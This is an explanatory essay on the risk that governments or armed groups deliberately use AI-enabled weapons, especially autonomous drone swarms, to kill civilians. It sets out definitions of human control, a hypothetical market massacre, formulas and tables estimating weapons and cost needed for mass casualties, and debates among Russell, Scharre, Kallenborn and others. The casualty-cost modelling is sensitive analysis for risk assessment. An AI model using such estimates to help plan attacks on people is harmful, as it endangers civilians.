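# Human misuse of AI weapons against people as a path to catastrophe

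## What counts as human misuse of an AI weapon

An AI weapon is a weapon, or a system that chooses targets for weapons, in which artificial intelligence does work that people used to do. This includes software that gives an air force a list of buildings to bomb, and a drone that someone launches towards an area to pick its own targets there. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) traces automation in weapons back to the Second World War torpedoes that homed in on sound. Dozens of countries have for years protected their warships with guns that automatically fire on incoming missiles. AI extends this automation to targets that are much harder to recognise, including people.

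Human misuse of an AI weapon is the deliberate use of a working weapon for unlawful killing, aggression or repression, including use that knowingly accepts unlawful civilian deaths. Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns machines that escape their makers' control, but a weapon could also do great harm while working as directed, if a government or an armed group used it to kill people. The main difficulties in applying the definition are telling misuse apart from accidents and deciding what counts as "knowingly" accepting unlawful deaths.

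### Which steps of an attack AI can take over

Armed forces divide an attack into steps. For fast-moving targets, the usual steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess, according to the international lawyer Aurel Sari in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). To compare weapons, it is enough to say that a person or machine has to find a possible target, identify it, choose it over others, approve the attack, carry out the strike and assess the result. The table shows how people and machines typically divide these steps for three kinds of AI weapon, though real systems vary.

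| Step | Targeting support system | Drone with terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | AI searches the data | Person | AI, within an area that people set |
| Identify | AI suggests, person may check | Person | AI, against a description that people wrote |
| Choose | AI ranks, person picks | Person | AI |
| Approve | Person | Person | Person, in advance, for a kind of target |
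| Strike | People, with a separate weapon | AI steers the final approach | AI |
| Assess | Person or AI | Person | Person or AI |

A targeting support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. It doesn't fire weapons, but it can shape a whole bombing campaign because the people who approve the strikes work from its list. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. "Person" in the approval row can therefore mean someone who spent an afternoon reading the intelligence file or someone who only glanced at a screen.

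An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human action. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the full US definition, which includes weapons that operators can override or stop.

A drone with terminal guidance differs from an autonomous weapon because a person picks its target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that, under the same Pentagon directive, a semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The phrase "specific groups" is somewhat open to interpretation. It also came up in September 2026, when government experts met under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons.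 In a United Nations transcript, their chair explains that it means a grouping the attackers have picked out, such as a particular formation. So an operator who selects "those six trucks on the bridge" has chosen the target, while one who selects "any army truck in this valley" has left the choice to the machine. The chair added that the experts' description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was built for. On that reading, a drone that can pick its own targets would seem to count as autonomous even while a pilot is flying it by hand.

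### One strike with three explanations

Suppose an army launches twenty autonomous weapons towards a town, and they kill sixty civilians. The versions of this case that follow differ only in the operators' intentions and the weapons' behaviour.

Suppose a commander wants the people of a town dead as punishment for sheltering rebels. Staff officers draw the search area around the market and set the weapons to attack the people in it. The attack that follows is human misuse, because people chose to kill the townspeople and the weapons worked as they were set to.

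Or the commander wanted to destroy a rebel convoy that was due to pass the town, and the weapons mistook farmers' pickups for the rebels' trucks. When the first pictures reached headquarters, the commander recalled the remaining weapons, and they came back. This is an accident because the operators intended a lawful attack and the weapons failed to carry it out.

If the operators give the same lawful order to attack the convoy, but the weapons leave their search area, fail to respond to the recall and go on attacking targets that nobody assigned to them, the case is one of loss of control. The operators' instructions no longer determine what the weapons do, and the operators cannot regain control in time.

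*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes AI risks along seven dimensions, including intent (whether someone meant the harm), competency (whether the system succeeded at something unwanted or failed at something wanted) and entity (whether the harm came from people, AI or both). It classes the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as intentional, competent and human. The massacre in the market would get the same three labels.

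"Competent" is the uncomfortable word. Better recognition software, more testing and a more reliable recall signal would all have helped the farmers with the pickups, but not the people whom the commander meant to kill. If anything, they make that case worse by giving the commander a more dependable weapon.

### Why human control does not prevent misuse

Human control means that people decide what the weapon is for, when it is used and against whom or what kind of target, and that the weapon does what they intend. The massacre meets every part of that definition. A weapon can be autonomous, meaning that it does the work between launch and impact itself, and still be under human control if the outcome follows from what people decided.

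People make many of the targeting decisions before launch. As Sari notes in the Lieber Institute article, they choose the criteria that define a category of targets, build the profile that the weapon will match against and set how confident a match must be. One of Sari's examples is the Israeli Harpy, which searches an area for air-defence radars. Its designers and operators decided beforehand that it would target hostile radars and which signals identify one, but the weapon selects the particular radar it hits.

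Other people use "human control" more strictly, to mean that a person approves each strike. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy contains no such requirement, although officials often cite one. The diplomats in Geneva have preferred a list of measures. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's expert group, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and asks states to secure it in several ways:

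- Autonomous weapons should operate under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of legal obligations.
- Their users should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention.
- Operators should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should be able to disable itself.
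- Its use should stay within a defined perimeter and be confined to military objects.

Most of these restrictions would not hinder a commander who wants the townspeople dead. His army has a chain of command, the attack is limited to one market and one morning, and the weapons neither rewrite their mission nor resist a shutdown. Someone planning the killings carefully would want most of these conditions anyway. Only the restriction to military objects and a separate paragraph forbidding attacks on civilians prohibit what he plans. Both restate the law of war, the rules on whom and what anyone may attack in armed conflict, which already cover rifles and which the commander has already decided to break.

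The draft says that human control is needed to make the use of these weapons comply with international law, so one could fairly argue that a massacre does not count as human control in the draft's sense. That reading may be right, but it changes little except the name for what happened in the market.

The requirement survived into the report that the experts adopted in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, though references to predictability and reliability dropped out. Governments with very different aims can accept this. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, Russia's delegate calls human control important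 for compliance, wants each state to choose its form, and sees no convincing case for further prohibitions. (The conference itself, in November, fell short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.)

Control rules are still useful because they address accidents and loss of control, which could also kill many people. Misuse needs a different sort of rule, one that still has some effect when the user is acting in bad faith. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The draft then before the experts had no such ban. The ICRC argues for it partly because experience with other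 weapons suggests that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse these ones, including outside war. A ban would not change what the commander wants to do, but it could make the plan harder to carry out because there would be fewer such weapons to buy or steal.

### Commanders who accept errors

The invented strike was a clear case because the commander wanted to hit either the townspeople or the convoy. Real cases can be less clear. Suppose a commander wants to kill only rebels but sets the weapons to attack on a loose match because a strict one produces too few targets. The staff have reported that about one match in five is a civilian. If each attack kills one person, a campaign of 5,000 attacks kills about 1,000 civilians. Everyone at headquarters knew roughly how many civilians would die, though none of them wanted any particular civilian dead.

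These errors are partly a human choice, because the weapon's users expect them and people set the confidence that a match must reach. But the law of war does not forbid every civilian death. As Sari explains in the Lieber Institute article, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and they may not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Whether the errors count as an accident or misuse therefore depends on what the commander knew about the error rate, what further checks were feasible and what the attacks were supposed to gain. The evidence for this tends to be in logs and memos that armies have little reason to publish.

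Whether an error counts as misuse also depends on how long people have had to notice it. An error rate that nobody could have known on the first day may be an honest mistake, but if the reports have come in by the thirtieth day and nobody has changed the setting, it is hard to call the result an accident. Automation bias complicates this, because an officer who trusts the software too much may sincerely not know how often it is wrong. That excuse is weaker for a superior who knew about the errors and left the officer no time to check.

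The definition of misuse includes knowingly accepting unlawful civilian deaths, so it covers the thirtieth day and probably not the first. Grouping reckless bombing with planned massacres is open to serious objection when assigning blame, but less so when estimating how many people might die, because a reckless campaign can kill as many as a planned one.

### How large the harm is, and how it could come about

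Two thresholds help distinguish claims about different scales of harm. A mass killing is the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 civilians in one campaign, a conventional threshold in statistical research on atrocities. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10 million people. This figure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Maas and colleagues quote their definition, under which 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would count as a global catastrophe, while 10,000 deaths might not.

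Within that range, writers have set different thresholds for catastrophe. Maas and colleagues chose one million deaths, occurring within minutes to several years and across several regions of the world. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm. A claim that AI weapons do or do not pose a catastrophic risk means little without a stated threshold, because the answer can depend on which number is used.

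The smallest mass killing is 1,000 civilian deaths and a global catastrophe is 10 million, so evidence that AI weapons could help someone cause the first is weak evidence that they could help cause the second. Maas and colleagues thought autonomous weapons unlikely to reach even their lower threshold in the near term, given what such weapons cost and how many industry could make. They saw much more potential for catastrophe in combining AI with nuclear weapons. In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) likewise calls the integration of AI into nuclear command the most serious long-term risk. Conventional weapons, meaning those that are not nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological, are further from being able to cause a global catastrophe.

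Human misuse of AI weapons could lead to catastrophe by three routes. The first is direct killing at scale, in which a state or an armed group uses AI weapons to kill civilians in numbers that once required many willing people. This is the reasoning behind the claim that drone swarms, many drones that coordinate toward a shared goal, are weapons of mass destruction. The second is more or larger wars, if leaders become more willing to start or widen a war because they would spend less money and lose fewer soldiers. This route counts as misuse when the war is one of aggression, but not when it begins with a false alarm. The third is rule by force, in which armed machines let a ruler kill or frighten opponents without depending on soldiers who might refuse.

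*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) is an early attempt to place such weapons among the other dangers of AI. It sorts risks by the power of the AI and by the agent whose choices cause the disaster. Power gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare, and the agent shows whether prevention should aim at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. Military drones fall at the low end of the power scale, under "narrow AI", which is good at particular tasks and cannot improve itself. The categories for human agency are close to the distinctions above. "Slaughter-bot swarms" appear under human terror, which covers states that build and use AI weapons as well as terrorists. A wrong command to a robotic army appears under human error. Another heading covers people who "rationally" accept a small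 chance of disaster for their own gain. The commander with the loose match is similar, but accepts a small number of near-certain deaths.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the risks into four groups: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Misuse of a weapon belongs in the first group, though the weapon may exist because of competition between states.

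Turchin and Denkenberger briefly discuss all three routes. They write that cheap manufacture and precise targeting could turn clouds of drones into weapons of mass destruction, that an arms race in swarms could end in an accidental global war, and that killer drones could be used to suppress dissent, perhaps to the point of global totalitarianism. They thought such drones were more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe on their own. But they define catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilization, a far higher threshold than 10 million deaths, and they left the relative probabilities of the risks on their list to future work.

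## Estimates of how many people AI weapons could kill

To judge how likely such a catastrophe is, we need a rough idea of how many people a given stock of weapons could kill and what the stock would cost. Several writers have tried to estimate this, mostly for small autonomous drones. Their estimates differ enormously, mainly because they disagree about the price of a weapon and how many weapons would succeed.

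### Weapons that need no operators

Estimates usually start from an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. *Robots in war* (Russell, 2016) compares autonomous weapons with Kalashnikov rifles. A million rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need roughly a whole country behind them, whereas a few people are enough to acquire and program a million autonomous weapons. Russell calls a weapon scalable if its owner can do more damage just by having more of it.

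In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), Russell points out that Google answers billions of queries by adding computers rather than people. If killing scales in the same way, the death toll depends on how many weapons someone can buy. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against autonomous weapons, goes further in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, where it says the level of harm depends "solely" on the number of weapons in the arsenal.

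A million autonomous weapons would need no operators, but people would still have to build, store, maintain and move them, and those under attack would try to stop them. If 1,000 pilots each flew ten drones a day, they would take 100 days to use up a million drones, whereas a million autonomous drones could all attack on the first day. Over a long war, the two stockpiles might kill similar numbers of people, but the autonomous one would do so faster and with far fewer people taking part.

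Russell (2022), in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, adds that someone could set such weapons to kill only the members of one ethnic group, or all the men of fighting age in a city, and leave the buildings standing. He also notes that the killing could grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line like the first use of a nuclear weapon.

Russell thought diplomats needed to see this, so in 2017 he helped make a short film, *Slaughterbots*, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. It premiered at that November's CCW meeting. The film alternates between a sales pitch by the head of a fictional arms company and a series of untraceable massacres whose victims include students and members of the US Congress. The company claims that $25 million of drones can wipe out half a city, as Zachary Kallenborn recounts in an article for the Modern War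 Institute. Synced (2017) quotes Russell as putting the price of real ones at $20 to $50 each. At those prices, $25 million buys between 500,000 and 1.25 million drones, enough to kill half the people in a fairly large city if nearly every drone kills someone.

### From weapons to deaths

A simple formula makes the assumptions easier to see:

deaths = weapons × share that get through × chance that each kills

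In an invented example, someone buys 1 million weapons at $1,000 each, 25% of them get through, and 20% of those kill one person each. That gives 50,000 deaths for $1 billion, or $20,000 per death.

Two of these numbers have some basis in the war in Ukraine, but the 20% is a guess. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, puts the price of a typical attack drone at $500 and the price of an add-on that lets it home in on a target by itself at about the same. Choussat also reports that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets.

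With these numbers, a mass killing of 1,000 civilians takes 20,000 weapons and $20 million, which almost any government and some armed groups could afford. A global catastrophe of 10 million deaths takes 200 million weapons and $200 billion. The table shows how the estimate for 10 million deaths changes when one term is varied at a time, and then when all of them are varied together.

| Change to the example | Weapons for 10 million deaths | Cost |
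|---|---|---|
| None | 200 million | $200 billion |
| Each weapon costs $100 | 200 million | $20 billion |
| Each weapon costs $5,000 | 200 million | $1 trillion |
| 75% get through | 67 million | $67 billion |
| 5% get through | 1 billion | $1 trillion |
| 80% of those kill | 50 million | $50 billion |
| 2% of those kill | 2 billion | $2 trillion |
| $100, 75% and 80% | 17 million | $1.7 billion |
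| $5,000, 5% and 2% | 10 billion | $50 trillion |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 30,000, although no number in either is absurd. This is a reason to be wary of any estimate, alarming or reassuring, that is given without its assumptions.

The terms also affect one another. A very large attack might exhaust the defenders' ammunition, which would raise the share of weapons that get through. But many weapons would target the same people, and survivors would hide. Killing ten million people would probably take attacks on many cities, and after the first attack the other cities would have some warning. The millionth weapon would probably kill fewer people than the first, though nobody has shown this.

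Maas and colleagues argue that if a single weapon could kill dozens of people, the supply of explosives would limit the attack. The attack would then look more like ordinary bombing, which armies can already do.

### Published estimates of the cost

Maas and colleagues report a $40 million estimate from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose assumptions are close to the film's in how much they favor the attacker. Aguirre assumed that each weapon costs $100 and that half of them succeed, then doubled the total to pay for delivery. At that rate, 100,000 casualties cost $40 million, or $400 each, which is a fiftieth of the cost in the worked example. His weapons cost a tenth as much and succeed ten times as often, but his figure also includes delivery, which doubles it and which the example leaves out.

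Maas and colleagues compare the $40 million with the cost of nuclear weapons, citing estimates of $4.9 million for one type of American bomb and between $18 million and $53 million for a North Korean warhead. Even on Aguirre's numbers, a swarm costs about as much as a warhead that could kill a similar number of people. On the worked example's numbers, killing 100,000 people would cost $2 billion, enough to pay for roughly 40 to 110 North Korean warheads. Maas and colleagues also cite a 1969 UN study that found biological weapons to be by far the cheapest way to cause civilian casualties and conventional weapons the most expensive, though they warn that its figures are badly out of date.

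They conclude that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically so". They add that someone might still choose swarms because drones don't depend on closely guarded materials such as enriched uranium. That matters more than the price, because an $18 million warhead is a bargain only for a government that already has a nuclear programme.

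Turchin's 2018 paper *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* uses a deliberately crude model to estimate the cost of killing everyone with drones. He rounds the world's population up to 10 billion, assigns each person one drone at $30 (then the price of a small camera drone), and assumes that every drone finds and kills its victim. The total is $300 billion, which he considers too much even for a superpower. That figure leaves out delivery and all defences. At $10 a drone, the total falls to $100 billion, which he takes as the most that a superpower would spend on one weapon. He thinks mass production might bring the price of a drone close to $1.

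He concludes that drones could become a global catastrophic risk only under four conditions:

- General AI arrives late compared with narrow AI and cheap manufacturing, since otherwise a more capable AI would be the greater danger.
- Drones cost less than $1 each.
- Defences lag behind.
- Armed forces come to see swarms as a strategic weapon for killing civilians.

The first condition looks less likely to hold than it did in 2018, because general-purpose AI has advanced so fast, and the second is far from being met. Turchin thought swarms alone were unlikely to become an existential risk (one that threatens human extinction) and suggested a 1% chance, without deriving the figure. He was more worried that they would add to the destruction in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons.

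This is less comforting than it sounds, because Turchin was considering the death of nearly everyone. Ten million deaths are a thousandth of his total, so they would cost only $300 million in his crude model. The worked example's $200 billion is higher because of the price of a real weapon and the number of weapons that fail.

### Whether anyone could make enough of them

Manufacturing volume is a firmer check on these estimates than price. Maas and colleagues cite worldwide sales of about 5 million consumer drones in 2020 and a forecast of 9.6 million for 2030. Making 200 million weapons would take the whole world forty years at the 2020 rate and about twenty-one at the 2030 rate. Killing one million people, which is their threshold, would take 20 million weapons, or four years of sales at the 2020 rate. This is consistent with their remark that attacks on that scale could become feasible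 if commercial supply chains made only weapons.

Their figures for military drones are out of date. They cite a 2019 forecast that armed forces worldwide would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. According to Choussat, drones now cause 80% of the casualties in the war in Ukraine, which would be impossible with so few. Even on the generous assumption that the world's factories could now make 20 million suitable drones a year, four times the consumer sales of 2020, a stock of 200 million would take ten years to build, and other governments would probably notice.

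A determined state could build more factories. Maas and colleagues accept that governments have often spent huge sums on weapons they thought decisive, and they mention that in 2020 the US Navy was discussing attacks by up to a million drones. In the worked example, that many drones would kill 50,000 people. This would be one of the worst massacres in decades, but only 0.5% of the death toll that defines a global catastrophe.

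### Kallenborn's case for calling swarms weapons of mass destruction

In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, Kallenborn (2020), an analyst who studies both drones and weapons of mass destruction, notes that the US government alone has used twenty definitions of "weapon of mass destruction". He sets these aside and identifies three reasons people treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a separate class: how much harm they do, how poorly they distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the unusual way they kill. He then assesses armed, fully autonomous drone swarms on each of the three.

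Kallenborn argues that a swarm can pass any threshold for mass casualties because its owner can always add more drones, and he gives the example of 10,000 drones carrying large bombs and missiles. But almost any conventional weapon can pass any threshold in large enough numbers. An air force of 10,000 bombers with human crews would also pass, yet few people would call it a weapon of mass destruction. The argument distinguishes swarms from other conventional weapons only if it includes Russell's point about operators. Kallenborn makes a version of this point when he says that people cannot direct thousands of drones at once, so large swarms will tend to become autonomous. He also concedes that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction. When he wrote, the closest real case was an attack on Russian bases in Syria with 13 drones, and the two sides disagreed about whether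 it had damaged anything.

Kallenborn's second premise is that these swarms cannot adequately tell civilians from soldiers. The software would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, then a soldier from a farmer who owns a rifle, then a fighting soldier from a wounded one. He thought no existing system could do this in general, though he allowed exceptions for specific targets described in advance and for places with few civilians. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast with Russell, he added that a small error rate produces many errors across 10,000 drones, and that if the drones share information, one drone's mistake can spread to all the others.

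Better software could weaken this premise. The premise also concerns accidents more than misuse, except where commanders know the error rate and use the weapons anyway. It can be true even if Russell is right to fear that the weapons will be selective enough to pick out an ethnic group. Sorting people by appearance is easier than judging whether someone is taking part in a battle, so a weapon too crude for a lawful attack could still be used for a massacre.

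The third premise does not hold, by Kallenborn's own account. Drones kill with ordinary bullets and explosives, while germs, nerve agents and radiation require special defences and can keep harming people long after an attack. His classification therefore rests on the other two premises, and the first holds only for very large swarms.

*Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, by Viveros Álvarez, makes size an explicit condition for the label. The UN General Assembly's definition covers future weapons whose destructive effect is comparable to that of existing weapons of mass destruction. On this view, a swarm qualifies only once it is large enough to match them. This seems easier to defend than applying the label to the whole category, but it leaves open how many weapons that takes and who could afford them.

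Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have some legal effect, since treaties already forbid placing such weapons on the seabed or in orbit, but it would not change the estimate of deaths. Kallenborn himself expected swarms to be a poor deterrent compared with nuclear weapons, because an enemy could defend against them in many ways.

### Scharre's objections to the film

Paul Scharre led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film *Slaughterbots* effective propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. He disputed four of the film's assumptions, though not its technology. Mind Matters (2018) quotes them from his article: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of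 mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to fanciful.

The film's terrorists need all four assumptions to hold, but a government that turned its own weapons on civilians would need only the first two. Much of Scharre's argument is therefore about who could carry out such an attack, and it largely doesn't apply to states.

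Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and two colleagues replied in January 2018, and *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reprints long extracts. They answered that manufacturers were already mass-producing small drones for use against soldiers, that a buyer could easily turn these on civilians, and that orders would rise sharply once one operator could launch thousands. They cited the Blitz as an example of defences failing. Britain had every reason to stop the German bombers, yet after nine months and 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective.

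They argued that autonomous drones would probably cost terrorists less than AK-47s, and that the Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could have bought millions of drones if a black market existed. At the worked example's price, that budget would buy 2 million weapons, which would kill 100,000 people. This assumes that the group spends its entire budget on the weapons, leaving nothing for its fighters, and that it can find a seller.

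The Blitz has proved a poor comparison. If three-quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets, defences and technical failures together stop far more than 1.5%. But the three-quarters figure comes from a front line where both armies have spent years on countermeasures, and most cities have none. Scharre told Breaking Defense (2019) that a bigger threat gives people a bigger incentive to invest in defences. That seems right, but they may not invest until after the first attack. Attackers also adapt, for example by using drones that choose their own targets and so don't need the radio link that jammers disrupt.

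In a follow-up for CNAS (2018), Scharre observed that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but differed over how people and institutions would respond. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted that armed groups would carry out more drone attacks, and that these would be larger and more autonomous, but doubted that they would reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. Russell told Breaking Defense that a working prototype was already possible and that mass production was the barrier. He had made a similar point to Crowder (2017), saying that chemical weapons are easy to make and that the treaty against them succeeds by keeping large quantities off the market.

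So the main question is whether anyone will decide to make these weapons in very large numbers. A contributor to Lawfare estimated that mass production would not be difficult. But a sceptic replying to the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that three years after the film nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, and took this as a sign that they were not so easy to make or so useful after all. A secret programme could hide a prototype, but probably not a stock of 200 million.

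### Whether civilians are easier targets

Choussat argues that sceptics may miss the danger if they judge it by what armies use in combat. Armies still use human pilots because machines struggle to tell enemies from friends, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. An attacker who wants to kill civilians and doesn't care which ones only needs a weapon that can recognise a human being and reach one. Autonomous weapons could therefore be capable of massacring civilians well before they are good enough for battle.

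This is convincing as a claim about recognition. It also removes any reassurance that Kallenborn's second premise might offer, because a weapon that cannot tell a farmer from a soldier is no less useful to someone who intends to kill both.

But besides recognizing people, the weapon must find those who are hiding, and do so cheaply. The existing drones that Choussat describes as able to search unfamiliar places for people typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. Choussat thinks a disposable version for use against civilians would cost only thousands, either now or within years. This may well prove correct, but it is a forecast that relies partly on cheap equipment researchers have demonstrated only in principle.

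Choussat accepts that most countries have no motive to build a weapon that cannot discriminate, because discrimination is useful in battle. The likely buyers are rogue states that want a deterrent and governments that want to arm terrorist proxies. They are a smaller market than all the world's armies, and small markets don't usually bring prices down. Buyers could get around this by buying ordinary military drones and turning them on civilians, as Russell and Tegmark suggested. A buyer who wants a deterrent must also believe that it would work. Choussat sees swarms as easier to contain than germs and more threatening to a whole city than chemicals, but Kallenborn doubted that a government would rely on a weapon that its enemy might shoot down.

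The formula leaves out deaths that follow an attack. Choussat notes that survivors in a city might be unable to leave their homes safely for food or medical care, and expects this to be worse than the attack itself. If two more people died later for each person killed directly, the worked example's 50,000 deaths would become 150,000, and killing 10 million people would take 67 million weapons instead of 200 million. Choussat gives no figure for these later deaths, which would depend on how quickly the defenders could clear the city. Still, sieges and blockades have often killed more people through hunger and disease than through weapons, so it would be a mistake to leave these deaths out.

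### Price and autonomy since the film

The early writers underestimated the price of these weapons. Russell's $20 to $50, Turchin's $30 and Aguirre's $100 were closer to the price of a toy or hobby drone than to that of a weapon. By Choussat's figures, a combat drone that can home in on its target costs around $1,000, ten to fifty times as much. The gap could be smaller for a drone that only had to attack unprotected people, which might cost less than one built to destroy vehicles. Turchin also relied on a projection that 67 million consumer drones would be sold in 2021, whereas Maas and colleagues give a figure of 5 million for 2020.

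Predictions that autonomous weapons were decades away were wrong. Russell recalls the Russian ambassador telling him in 2017 that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Kallenborn quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who thought in 2012 that even limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to 50 years. The World Economic Forum (2022) reported that only relatively large drones could then carry the computing hardware needed for full autonomy. Choussat writes that fist-sized drones and systems that track people were already at the front in 2026, but had not yet been combined into a single cheap weapon that hunts by itself.

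In 2015, Russell's robotics colleagues told him that autonomous weapons were "18 months, tops" away. If they meant weapons in everyday use, their estimate was too early. More than a decade later, people still fly most of the small attack drones in Ukraine and leave only the last stretch to AI. The $500 drone usually has a pilot, so it doesn't confirm the scaling argument, which is about weapons that don't need one. If a weapon that needed no pilot cost $3,000, and the other numbers in the worked example stayed the same, 10 million deaths would cost $600 billion.

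## How cheaper force could lead to more and larger wars

In the worked example, killing ten million people directly would take 200 million AI weapons. A war could kill as many people with far fewer AI weapons, since artillery, hunger or nuclear weapons could cause most of the deaths. The AI weapons would only have to make the war more likely or help it spread, by letting leaders risk fewer of their own soldiers.

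Cheaper fighting could plausibly lead to more of it, but this isn't obvious. Two governments that both see a war coming could make a deal instead, which would cost even less.

### Why governments fight when they could make a deal

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats war between rational states as a failure of bargaining. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so both would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement the war ends in. In his example, two players can split $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

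The same reasoning applies to two states, A and B, if the total value of what they are disputing is set at 1. Let p be the chance that A would win a war, and let cA and cB be what the war would cost each side. A will accept any share larger than p − cA, and B will let A have any share smaller than p + cB. The gap between these limits is cA + cB. So if the two sides agree on p and fighting costs anything at all, some deal is better for both than war, and cheaper weapons alone don't change that. This assumes that neither side likes taking risks and that they can divide what they are disputing.

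They do change how much the two sides can disagree and still find a deal. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at p, and B puts its own at r. If the two add up to more than 1, at least one side is too optimistic. A deal then exists only if

p + r − 1 ≤ cA + cB

In other words, the disagreement about who would win can be no larger than the combined costs of fighting. The table uses invented costs.

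| Case | A's cost | B's cost | Largest disagreement that allows a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides fight with soldiers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A replaces most of its soldiers | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Both replace most of their soldiers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Cheap drones help B to defend itself | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If each side is 65% sure of winning, their estimates disagree by 0.3. In the first row, A insists on at least 0.45 of what is at stake and B will concede up to 0.55, so they can make a deal. In the second row, A insists on at least 0.60 but B will still concede only up to 0.55, so no deal is acceptable to both.

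The costs of war in the model are relative to what is at stake. Soldiers' deaths weigh heavily when a government only mildly wants what it would be fighting for, and much less when its survival is in question. If machines make a difference, it should mainly be in wars that leaders could easily have avoided.

Fearon also argues that rational governments can disagree about who would win, even though they could share what they know, because they have secrets and reasons to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Their estimates of Russia's chance of winning differed by nearly 0.5, too much for a deal in the first row of the table. Japan couldn't easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled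 it.

AI weapons may make this problem worse. Satellite images can show how many tanks a rival has, but not how well its drone software recognises a tank. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, writes that governments guard their military AI so closely that others cannot assess their intentions and tend to assume the worst. So the weapons could widen disagreements while reducing the losses and expense that discourage states from fighting over them. Nobody has measured either effect in a real dispute, though, and the model predicts only the direction of the effects, not their size.

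It also treats each state as a single person who both orders the war and suffers the losses. Fearon says he thinks it very important in practice that leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, but he sets this aside, along with irrational leaders. This is a large omission for AI weapons, because replacing soldiers with machines gives a lot of political freedom to a prime minister who would lose an election over soldiers' deaths, but little to a dictator who was never troubled by them. An attacker that uses machines can also still face sanctions, lost trade and the bombing of its own cities.

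### Equal and unequal rivals

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) addresses the politics that Fearon left out. It argues that autonomous weapons would make the world more violent by making it politically easier to start a war, even if they met basic military ethics and killed no more civilians than a conventional war would.

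A state with AI weapons could invade a weaker rival with few deaths on its own side, and so face less opposition at home to a war of aggression. The weaker state would normally deter such an invasion by threatening to kill the invader's soldiers. If there are hardly any soldiers to kill, it may instead turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on the invader's civilians. Civilian deaths would then offset some of the soldiers' lives saved by using AI weapons.

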